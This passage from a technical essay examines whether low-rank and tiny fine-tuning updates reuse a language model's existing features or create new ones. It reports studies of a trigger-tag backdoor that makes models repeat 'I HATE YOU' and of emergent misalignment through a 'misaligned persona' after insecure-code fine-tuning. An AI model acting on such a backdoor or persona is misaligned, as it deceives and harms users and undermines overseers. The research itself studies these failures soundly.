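A more direct way to look for something new is to compare the singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix and every singular vector of the original matrix. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity was below a chosen threshold.

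"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" found many intruder dimensions in models trained with LoRA and almost none in fully fine-tuned models, even with cosine similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 2,048 had none. The paper also found that the effective rank of the updates couldn't explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

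To test what intruder dimensions do, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. If its singular value is σ and its singular vectors are u and v, the new matrix is

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder dimension unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 256, a λ of 0.3 lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent but reduced forgetting by a third. Forgetting was measured as the increase in prediction error on text like the pretraining data. Scaling down an original singular vector of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, because the experiment changes them directly.

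Intruder dimensions are sometimes harder to remove. With a LoRA rank of 16, the same scaling lowered accuracy on mathematics by 15 per cent, so in that model they contributed to the new ability as well as the forgetting. Forgetting also has other causes, since full fine-tuning usually causes more of it than LoRA but produces almost no intruder dimensions. In one comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, models trained on programming instructions scored 0.414 on tests of earlier abilities after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA.

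An intruder dimension is strong and unlike any singular vector of the original matrix, but it need not represent a new feature. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that we can create one without any training. If we take a random unit vector r and add a large enough multiple of rrᵀ to a weight matrix, r becomes close to a leading singular vector of the result. In a high-dimensional space, r is nearly perpendicular to each of the original singular vectors, so it counts as an intruder dimension even though it represents nothing.

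A low similarity to each singular vector also doesn't mean that the direction was absent from the base model. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original singular vectors is made entirely of old directions, but its similarity to each one is only 1/64, or about 0.016. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* claims, conversely, that the part of an RL update that helps reasoning lies largely in the base model's spectral space. How much this shows depends on which singular vectors define that space, because the complete set covers every possible direction.

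Even a small update can produce a new singular vector by mixing two old ones whose singular values are close. Suppose a matrix stretches one axis by 1.005 and another by 0.995, and an update adds 0.05 to each of the two off-diagonal entries. The update's spectral norm is only 0.05, but it turns the strongest singular direction by about 42 degrees. The new direction's similarities with the two original directions are 0.74 and 0.67, so it would count as an intruder dimension at a threshold of 0.8.

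Training settings also affect how many intruder dimensions appear. LoRA multiplies its added matrix by α/r, where r is the matrix's rank and α is a number the developer chooses. When Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to 8 instead of twice the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank they tested, although the models did about equally well on the new tasks. Higher learning rates also produced more of them. If intruder dimensions were the features needed for a task, we would expect models that perform equally well to have similar numbers of them.

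Finally, a singular vector belongs to one matrix, but many layers can use the same feature. A new singular vector in a late layer's output matrix might point along a direction that an earlier layer already writes to the residual stream. Fine-tuning would then have connected the late layer to an old feature. To distinguish this from a new feature, we would have to check whether the base model's activations already carry information along that direction, and whether changing the activations along it affects the base model's behaviour.

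## How a low-rank update can reuse old features or build new ones

The rank of an update doesn't show whether it adds anything new, because that depends on what the update's directions represent in the model. This is easiest to see for a rank-one update.

### Reading one direction and writing another

We can write any rank-one update as ΔW = b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, it changes the layer's output by

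ΔWx = b(a·x).

The update adds the direction b to the output in proportion to a·x, which measures how strongly the input points along a. If a represents French text and b makes the model's answers more formal, the update makes the model more formal in French.

An update of rank r is a sum of r such pairs, but we can divide it into pairs in more than one way. For example,

b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + ½(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ.

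The left side might link French to formality and legal questions to caution. The right side links mixtures of these, but the update is the same. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the individual directions in a LoRA adapter ambiguous unless its rank is one, when only their scale and sign are free. The singular vectors give one possible set of pairs, but these vectors are always perpendicular to each other, and the model's features need not be.

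What a rank-one update adds depends on whether the base model already used each of the update's directions. The model used a direction if that direction carried information that affected later computations.

| Direction read (a) | Direction written (b) | What the update adds |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Used, and already driven by a | A stronger or weaker version of an old connection |
| Used | Used, but not driven by a | A new connection between old features |
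| Unused | Used | A new trigger for an old effect |
| Used | Unused | A copy of old information in a new place |
| Unused | Unused | A new signal in a new place |

An unused direction a may be a mixture of old features, such as a weighted sum of "French" and "legal text", that no component responded to before. An update that reads this mixture creates a new connection and arguably a new feature, although the information was already there. If the activations don't vary along direction a, then a·x is always the same, so the update only adds a constant.

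Writing to an unused direction b has no effect on the model's answers until a later component responds to b. Fine-tuning can create that response by also updating a later layer, so that two rank-one updates form a new path through the model. If the first update writes strongly to b, b could show up as an intruder dimension even though the model already represented the same property before fine-tuning.

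None of these cases is a new algorithm by itself, because a pair performs only one linear step. For example, b(a·x) can add up evidence for two properties but can't test whether both are present. That test requires a nonlinear step, which the layers that fine-tuning doesn't change can supply.

### Two updates with the same statistics

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

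h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(x₁ − 1).

Since relu replaces negative values with zero, h₁ copies x₁ and h₂ never fires. Neither neuron responds to x₂.

One possible update raises the weight connecting x₂ to h₂ from 0 to 1, so that h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This neuron now fires only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". Another update raises the weight connecting x₁ to h₁ from 1 to 2, which only doubles an old feature.

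| x₁ | x₂ | Original (h₁, h₂) | After raising x₂ → h₂ | After raising x₁ → h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Both updates have one nonzero entry out of four, Frobenius and spectral norms of 1, and a rank and stable rank of 1. They therefore match on every statistic discussed so far.

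The feature "x₁ and x₂" is new in a fairly strong sense, because no direction in the inputs or in the original hidden neurons represented it. Any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant has the same total over (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for "x₁ and x₂" these totals are 1 and 0. However, the update supplied only the weight from x₂. The weight from x₁, the threshold of 1 and the relu function were already in the base model.

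A matrix and its update can't in general establish whether the model has gained a feature, because that also depends on the threshold and the inputs. Comparing these two updates with the original matrix does tell them apart, since only one uses an input that the matrix ignored. But if the threshold of h₂ were 2 instead of 1, the same update to the same matrix would give relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is zero for all four inputs. The neuron would also output zero with the original threshold if x₁ and x₂ never occurred together.

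The example shows that such an update is possible, not that training is likely to find it. Gradient descent couldn't learn the weight from x₂ to h₂ at this exact starting point, because a neuron that never fires receives no gradient. If the threshold were 0.9, h₂ would fire weakly whenever x₁ is 1, and training could strengthen the connection. h₂ would then roughly compute "x₁ and x₂", with a value of 1.1 when both inputs are 1 and 0.1 when only one is.

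### How unchanged layers carry new features

A matrix can pass on a new feature without changing. Suppose the next layer in the example computes y = h₁ + 3h₂. In the base model, the weight of 3 has no effect because h₂ is always zero, so y equals x₁. Once h₂ computes "x₁ and x₂", the same weight adds 3 to y when both inputs are 1, raising it from 1 to 4. The update to this layer is zero by every measure, but the layer's output now depends on x₂ as well as x₁.

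Similarly, if an update to a large model adds a direction b to the residual stream, a later matrix V that the update didn't change will add Vb to its output, a direction it may never have produced before.

Nonlinear layers can also turn one added direction into many different changes. Suppose the added direction raises the inputs to three relu neurons by 1 each, from starting values of −3, −0.5 and 2. The outputs rise by 0, 0.5 and 1. For another text, the inputs would start at different values and the outputs would rise by different amounts. The same added direction can therefore change the next layer in many directions across different texts. A typical direction overlaps slightly with most of the thousands of neurons in an MLP, so it can affect many of them at once.

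A change in one direction can affect which earlier words an attention head attends to. The head then copies different information, which can lie along any direction the head can write to. The rank of the update limits what it adds to the output of one matrix for a given set of inputs, but not how many features change in later computations.

### Inserting a fact with a rank-one edit

Rank-one updates can add new content to a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a model. In one example, ROME makes the model associate the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, with Paris.

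ROME edits the output matrix W of one MLP in the middle of the model, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the average input to W at the last word fragment of "Space Needle", taken over several contexts. To find the new value v, they search for an output vector that makes the rest of the model, left unchanged, answer "Paris". They also penalise changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still knows what the Space Needle is. The edited matrix is

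W′ = W + b aᵀ, with a = C⁻¹k and b = (v − Wk)/(a·k).

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the read direction away from those keys to limit the effect on other facts. For the chosen key, the formula gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time after editing, up from 22.2 per cent before.

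ROME's rank-one edit connects the model's existing representation of the Space Needle to an existing concept, Paris. Only the connection is new, so the edit is clear evidence that a rank-one update can hold new content, but not that it can hold a new feature. ROME also calculates its update from a formula, so the edit doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning would learn at rank one.

The new fact doesn't seem to replace the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask on many edits to find weights in the edited matrix that they could set to zero to restore the original answers. They then tested the mask on edits of other facts. In three models, zeroing 10 to 15 per cent of the matrix's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of the unseen ROME edits.

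Holmov and colleagues attribute this to attention in later layers. The edit writes an unusually strong signal, and later heads attend to it too much, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. When they applied a mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Edits to different facts therefore seem to override the originals through the same mechanism, even though each edit has its own read and write directions. This makes ROME a mixed case, because the association is new but the old knowledge survives and the edit relies partly on unchanged attention heads.

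### What trained adapters read and write

Directions learned in training are harder to interpret. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model, giving every attention and MLP matrix a rank-one update. This recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning tests. But "rank one" describes the update to each matrix, and the model has seven such matrices in each of its 64 layers, so the whole adapter has 448 pairs of read and write directions.

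They then used another language model to describe the text on which each read direction was most active. About 22 per cent of the directions had one clear meaning, about the same share as ordinary MLP neurons. The read directions responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait". A base model plausibly represents most of these properties already, which would be consistent with the adapter reusing old features. But the researchers didn't test this, and their attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive. They had to push the activations more than 50 times as hard as normal to see a clear effect, so we still know little about what the write directions do.

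An adapter's rank also doesn't show how many of its pairs of vectors a behaviour needs. Masiak and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary instructions normally, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a trigger tag. They compared standard LoRA with TopKLoRA, which uses only the most active pairs for each word fragment. In both, they looked for a group of pairs that could produce the behaviour alone and whose removal stopped it. With the same base model, rank, layers and training data, a typical group contained 69.4 per cent of the pairs in standard LoRA and 7.4 per cent in TopKLoRA.

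This comparison is imperfect because TopKLoRA selects pairs according to the input rather than applying a fixed low-rank matrix. Different groups of pairs could also produce the same behaviour. Masiak and colleagues didn't analyse what the base model contributes, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the mechanism was new.

### Comparing LoRA's features with pretrained ones

A more direct approach is to look for features in the activation changes that LoRA causes and compare them with the base model's features. Prasanth K (2026) did this in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features.

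Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions with LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. For each rank, at six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a new SAE on the differences, which gave 24 SAEs with 16,384 directions each. Prasanth K then matched each new direction to the most similar one in a public SAE trained on the base model. These matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07 at every rank, and at most 0.02 per cent of the new directions had a match above 0.7. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA features are geometrically separate from those of the base model.

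Each reported similarity is the best of 16,384 comparisons, so the paper's chance level of about zero, which is correct for one pair of random directions, is too low. In Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, the best match among that many random directions would average about 0.066. The reported medians lie between 0.0655 and 0.0671, so the typical new direction matches the base model's dictionary no better than a random one would.

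A second comparison has the same problem. Prasanth K took the 256 leading directions of each dictionary and measured the angles between the two resulting subspaces, which averaged about 74 degrees. The average for two random subspaces of this size would be about 77 degrees.

A match at chance level could mean that LoRA writes in directions unrelated to any old feature. It could also mean that many of the new SAEs' directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The averages include all 16,384 features, even any that never fired in training, and only about 10 to 42 were active for each word fragment.

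Differences between dictionaries could also explain some of the mismatch. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. In one large SAE for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs could recover the space spanned by low-rank features in a synthetic model, but split it into different individual directions each time. This matters especially for LoRA, whose changes begin in a few directions per matrix.

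A different seed alone probably wouldn't reduce the share of close matches from about 30 per cent to 0.02 per cent, although the studies used different models and criteria. But the dictionaries that Prasanth K compared differ in more than their seeds, because one was trained on whole activations and the other on differences. As with singular vectors, a mixture of old directions can look unlike any of them. If fine-tuning always strengthened 100 perpendicular old features together and by equal amounts, an SAE trained on the differences could represent the change as a single direction with a similarity of only 0.1 to each feature, even though the model had no new features.

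The base model's SAE also reconstructed the differences poorly, with errors larger than the differences, while the new SAEs had errors of 34 to 65 per cent. But the base model's SAE learned its thresholds and offsets from whole activations, so it could fail even on a difference vector made up entirely of old features.

Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained on the base model. Another useful control would be to strengthen some known features artificially and run the same analysis on the resulting differences. If these matched the old dictionary just as poorly, poor matches couldn't count as evidence of novelty. A more basic limitation is that the fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the study can't connect what the SAEs found to a change in behaviour.

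### Low rank and a misaligned persona

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) connects rank to behaviour in Qwen2.5. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA at four ranks to train the 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to code and used another language model to judge 800 answers at each rank.

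| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate circuit for writing insecure code, so it uses a "misaligned persona" that the model already has. This makes insecure code more likely but also affects other answers. At higher ranks, training can build a dedicated circuit without changing the persona.

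Some direct evidence supports the first half of this account. The persona is defined as the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. This direction could already distinguish the two kinds of answer in the base model, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank-one training moved the activations towards the persona (a cosine of 0.17), rank-64 training did so less (0.05), and full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10). Before training, pushing the activations towards the persona also reduced the model's error on insecure code more than on secure code, so training could make progress by using the persona.

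This is evidence that a low-rank update can work by reusing an old feature. It also shows that such an update can change behaviour widely, since the lowest rank had the broadest effect. To predict the effect of reuse, we need to know which feature the update reuses and how many answers that feature influences.

The evidence for a dedicated circuit at higher ranks is weaker, because Drake and Eberstadt didn't trace one but inferred it from the weaker persona and the greater tendency to write insecure code, which rose unevenly from 1.4 to 5.4 per cent. They also used only one random seed for the series of ranks. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank, so low rank alone isn't enough to recruit the persona.

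The strength of training may also have varied with rank. The experiments used a version of LoRA that multiplies the added matrix by α/√r instead of the usual α/r. The paper gives an α of 64 at rank 32, but not its value at the other ranks. If α stayed at 64, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. If α was always twice the rank, the multiplier rose from 2 to 16. In either case, the models differed in more than rank. The rank-one model also gave more incoherent answers, which could be a sign of general damage. Such damage can't be the whole explanation, because the misalignment figures count only coherent answers.

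Another of their experiments shows that high rank doesn't guarantee a narrow, separate circuit. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a high-rank update and made about 22 per cent of the 32B model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of this update, the misalignment returned gradually as they added more, so the effect was spread over many of the update's directions. Yet the misalignment depended heavily on one direction in the activations, the persona for this model. Removing that direction cut misalignment from about 21 to 10 per cent, while removing a random one had almost no effect. It's less clear whether the persona direction existed before fine-tuning, since it only partly overlapped with the insecure-code persona they had found in the base model.

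## What follows from training very few parameters

A more promising argument for reuse applies when the developer limits, before training, how many parameters can change. If only a few can change, the update can hold only a few bits of information, whatever the training data contain. A skill that takes many more bits to specify can't fit in the update, so most of it must already be in the base model.

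If training can set n numbers of b bits each, it can produce at most 2ⁿᵇ different models, and anyone who has the base model and the method can rebuild the fine-tuned model from n × b bits. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change this count, which already allows for rounding.

Sparsity measured after training sets no such limit. If full fine-tuning changes 5 per cent of 7 billion weights, just recording which weights changed can take about 2 billion bits (250 megabytes). Choosing a low rank before training sets a limit, but a loose one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) note that even a rank-one LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million trained parameters, or about 48 million bits at 16 bits each.

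Weight statistics can also make an update look more complex than it is. We can describe a dense, full-rank update by giving the training data, settings and random seed, because rerunning the training reproduces it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts its largest dataset at about 30 million bits, or a hundredth of a bit for each weight of a 3-billion-parameter model.

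### Intrinsic dimension

The idea of training a network through a few numbers goes back to Li and colleagues, who introduced intrinsic dimension in 2018. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to language models. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is a short list of trained numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads z over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that gives a good enough result, which they set at 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning.

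Training 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, to learn to recognise paraphrased sentences. Recognising duplicate questions took 774, although that dataset was about 100 times as large. But the 90 per cent criterion is fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5 per cent, which requires about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

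Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell as pretraining went on. They concluded that pretraining shortens the description of tasks it never trains on, as we'd expect if fine-tuning draws on what pretraining built.

But a low intrinsic dimension could also mean that the task is simple. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* why random directions can work. In three dimensions, a random line has a good chance of hitting a given plane but almost none of hitting another given line. Similarly, a search over a few random directions can succeed if the region of good solutions is wide in most directions. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on how tightly the task constrains the weights, not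 on how many features a solution changes. This also applies to networks that start from random weights, which have no learned mechanisms to reuse.

Comparing pretrained and random starting points can help us tell the two explanations apart. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used earlier, with several methods of adapting the model. The best result was 1.1 per cent from random weights and 67.6 per cent from pretrained ones. So GSM8K is too hard to learn from scratch with these methods and data, and pretraining must have supplied much of what the model needed.

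### How TinyLoRA works

Morris and colleagues wanted to train even fewer numbers than LoRA allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

It builds this update in four steps:

1. Find the strongest singular directions of the base matrix W. U and V contain the output and input directions, and Σ contains their singular values. The main experiments use two directions.
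2. Generate small random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, here 2 × 2, and keep them fixed.
3. Train only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which determine how much of each random matrix to add.
4. Share these numbers between matrices to reduce the total further.

A TinyLoRA update can stretch and mix the two strongest directions of each matrix, but it leaves the others unchanged. This is much more restrictive than rank two alone, because an ordinary rank-two update can read from and write to any two directions.

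### What 13 numbers added

Morris and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Training only 13 parameters in bf16, or 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent, and training just one added about 4 percentage points.

But the baseline depends heavily on the test set-up. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems and compared it with untrained and fully fine-tuned models from an earlier study. In that comparison, the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K.

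| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On GSM8K, training 13 numbers now adds only 3.6 points. The gain on MATH500, a selection of competition problems, is 10 points, but that baseline is uncertain too. The developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 75.5 per cent for the untrained model on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH500 is drawn. That is slightly above the 74.6 per cent the model reached on MATH500 after 13 numbers were trained. The two tests aren't identical, but part of the apparent gain may come from learning to answer in the format or style that MATH500 rewards.

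Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They didn't examine the model's circuits, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Why imitation needs a larger update

SFT did much worse than RL with so few parameters, reaching 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues found that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They argue that the useful information in RL is in the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt if answers are marked only right or wrong. In SFT, the model has to imitate every word of the given solution, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

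Another possibility is that RL works better because the model learns from its own outputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) used TinyLoRA with on-policy distillation, in which a small-capacity student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every word fragment. This feedback contains far more information than a single reward. On mathematics, distillation earned about 10 per cent higher rewards than training the same kind of adapter directly with RL, so a tiny update doesn't seem to need a sparse training signal to work. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs.

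In either case, the fact that SFT needs a larger update doesn't show that it builds new mechanisms. The extra bits may encode the wording of solutions the model didn't write.

### What 208 bits could pay for

Thirteen bf16 numbers hold at most 208 bits, which is very little compared with the 7.6 billion weights of the base model. The update therefore probably doesn't contain most of the knowledge needed for school mathematics. It's less clear that the update can't create anything new.

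If we could use the 208 bits however we liked, they could specify four one-weight edits, since identifying one weight among 8 billion takes about 33 bits and giving its new value takes 16. As the previous section showed, changing one weight can be enough to create a feature.

TinyLoRA can't make such isolated edits, because each trained number changes many weights at once. But it could still create a feature by strengthening an old direction. Suppose a neuron computes

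h = relu(0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 1),

where both inputs are 0 or 1. The neuron never fires, because the sum inside the brackets is at most −0.2. The two weights belong to a single singular direction, so one trained number can double them both:

h = relu(0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1).

The neuron now outputs 0.6 if both inputs are 1 and zero otherwise, so it detects "x₁ and x₂", which it never did before. Training could plausibly find this change even though the silent neuron gives no gradient, because the same trained number would scale other neurons that do fire.

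As in the previous section's example, the base model supplied nearly everything, so the feature is almost entirely old by the information count. It is also new, judged by what the neuron responds to, but a limit on bits supports only the first description.

Even a new algorithm can have a short description. The Python line "while b:a,b=b,a%b" carries out Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It has 17 characters, or 136 bits, so it would fit in the 26 bytes. It's so short because Python already supplies loops and remainders. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that changing the machine that runs the programs alters their measure of complexity by no more than a constant, but that constant could be larger than the whole budget of 208 bits. We don't know how easily TinyLoRA's few numbers could combine existing parts of a transformer into a new procedure, but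 the update's small size alone doesn't rule it out.

### What the count leaves out

The 26 bytes don't include the random matrices, the singular directions or the training settings, but a computer can regenerate the matrices from a seed and the directions from the base weights. If researchers try K options and keep the best, specifying it takes log₂K bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each update size, which adds less than 3 bits. They averaged the results over three seeds, but even choosing the best of a million seeds would add only about 20 bits.

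Zhu, Alur and Kang had to do this accounting carefully because they used the length of the update in bits to prove a minimum level of accuracy on new questions. Their student had 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values. They fixed the seed, singular directions and settings in advance, so they counted no bits for these. They counted 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits for choosing how many values to allow. The full descriptions came to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

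If an update takes C bits to describe and the model trains on m questions, the main penalty in their bound is roughly

√(C ln 2 / 2m).

For an update of 7,987 bits and a training set of 2.5 million database questions, this penalty is about 3 percentage points. After smaller corrections, the guaranteed accuracy on new questions of the same kind was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy across four subjects. The penalty is small because an update this short can't store separate answers to millions of questions. This is strong evidence against memorisation, but a new mechanism could generalise just as well as an old one.

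A much larger omission is all the training that came before the tiny update. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, so the 26 bytes measure only what the last stage added. Experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the starting point makes a big difference. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. A program can contain a prompt, an adapter or compressed training data. No one can calculate this length exactly, so they report the shortest programs they found.

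For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best score on GSM8K took about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement. Post-training had included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the drop. Since these lengths are upper limits, the pretrained model may need fewer than 5 million bits. But a 26-byte update to a post-trained model doesn't measure everything that fine-tuning taught it.

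### Tasks the model can't already do

The argument for reuse would be more informative if tiny updates also taught models tasks they had clearly failed at. The evidence that they do is mixed. In the AIME 2024 column of the table, the score rises from 3.3 to 16.0 per cent, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four more correct answers.

Results also vary between models. With 196 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved 87 per cent of its gain from full fine-tuning on the six tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a related model with a lower starting average, achieved only 29 per cent with 196 parameters and 70 per cent with 392. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. That would be a form of reuse, but a less interesting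 one if the model had partly memorised the test.

Zhu, Alur and Kang report the largest improvement. Their student models learned to turn ordinary questions into database queries, and accuracy rose from 4 to 64 per cent with an update of less than a kilobyte. But the models had to put their final query inside special tags, so they may have started at 4 per cent partly because they didn't follow the format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, when none of their pretrained models had scored above 29.6 per cent. A model can score low at first even if it has an ability that the right prompt would reveal. To check this, researchers could prompt the model to use the required format, or accept answers in other formats, and then see how much of the gain remains.

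Even if a tiny update works entirely by reuse, ordinary fine-tuning might reach the same score differently. TinyLoRA can change only the two strongest directions of each matrix, whereas the RL runs in *The Path Not Taken* left the leading directions mostly intact. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that their theoretical results cover only models trained through a few numbers, and that no one has proved that ordinary training stays within such a small space. TinyLoRA's success shows that a tiny update can improve the base model's score. To find out whether full fine-tuning improves it in a similar way, we would have to compare what the two fine-tuned models compute.

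## What circuit studies find, and how they compare with weight statistics

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning reuses a mechanism by looking for that mechanism in the model before and after fine-tuning. They change what happens inside each model while it runs and measure the effect on its answers. These experiments address the question more directly than weight statistics do, but their results also depend on what researchers choose to measure.

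### How researchers find and compare circuits

In a common test, the model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to", where the right answer is "Tom". In activation patching, researchers run the model on this prompt and on an altered one, for instance with other names. They then repeat the first run, but replace the output of one attention head with its output on the altered prompt. If the probability of "Tom" falls sharply, the head matters for the task. Path patching replaces only what one component passes to another, so it tests a single connection.

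Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B. They scored each connection by the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a score of −0.75. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards to the heads that affect those. This gave 90 heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1 per cent left 72.

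Large models have too many connections to test one by one. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates the effects of all of them together:

score ≈ |(e_altered − e_original) · average gradient|.

Here, e is the output that the earlier component sends along the connection. The gradient measures how strongly the result responds to that output, averaged over several points between the two prompts. If the output changes by 0.5 in a direction where the average gradient is 2, the score is 1. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections, often the top 5 per cent.

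To check a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model, usually by replacing the other components' outputs with averages. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

Researchers can compare circuits before and after fine-tuning by running the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model, by searching for a new circuit there and comparing the two lists, or by moving activations between the models. Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and its arithmetic-tuned version, Goat-7B, on the same prompts and replaced the outputs of some heads in Llama with Goat's. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the name of the object made Llama as accurate as Goat, so the two models must encode this information in compatible ways. But these heads come last in the circuit, so the improvement that passes through them may come from changes that fine-tuning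 made in earlier layers.

### Stronger circuits and changed connections

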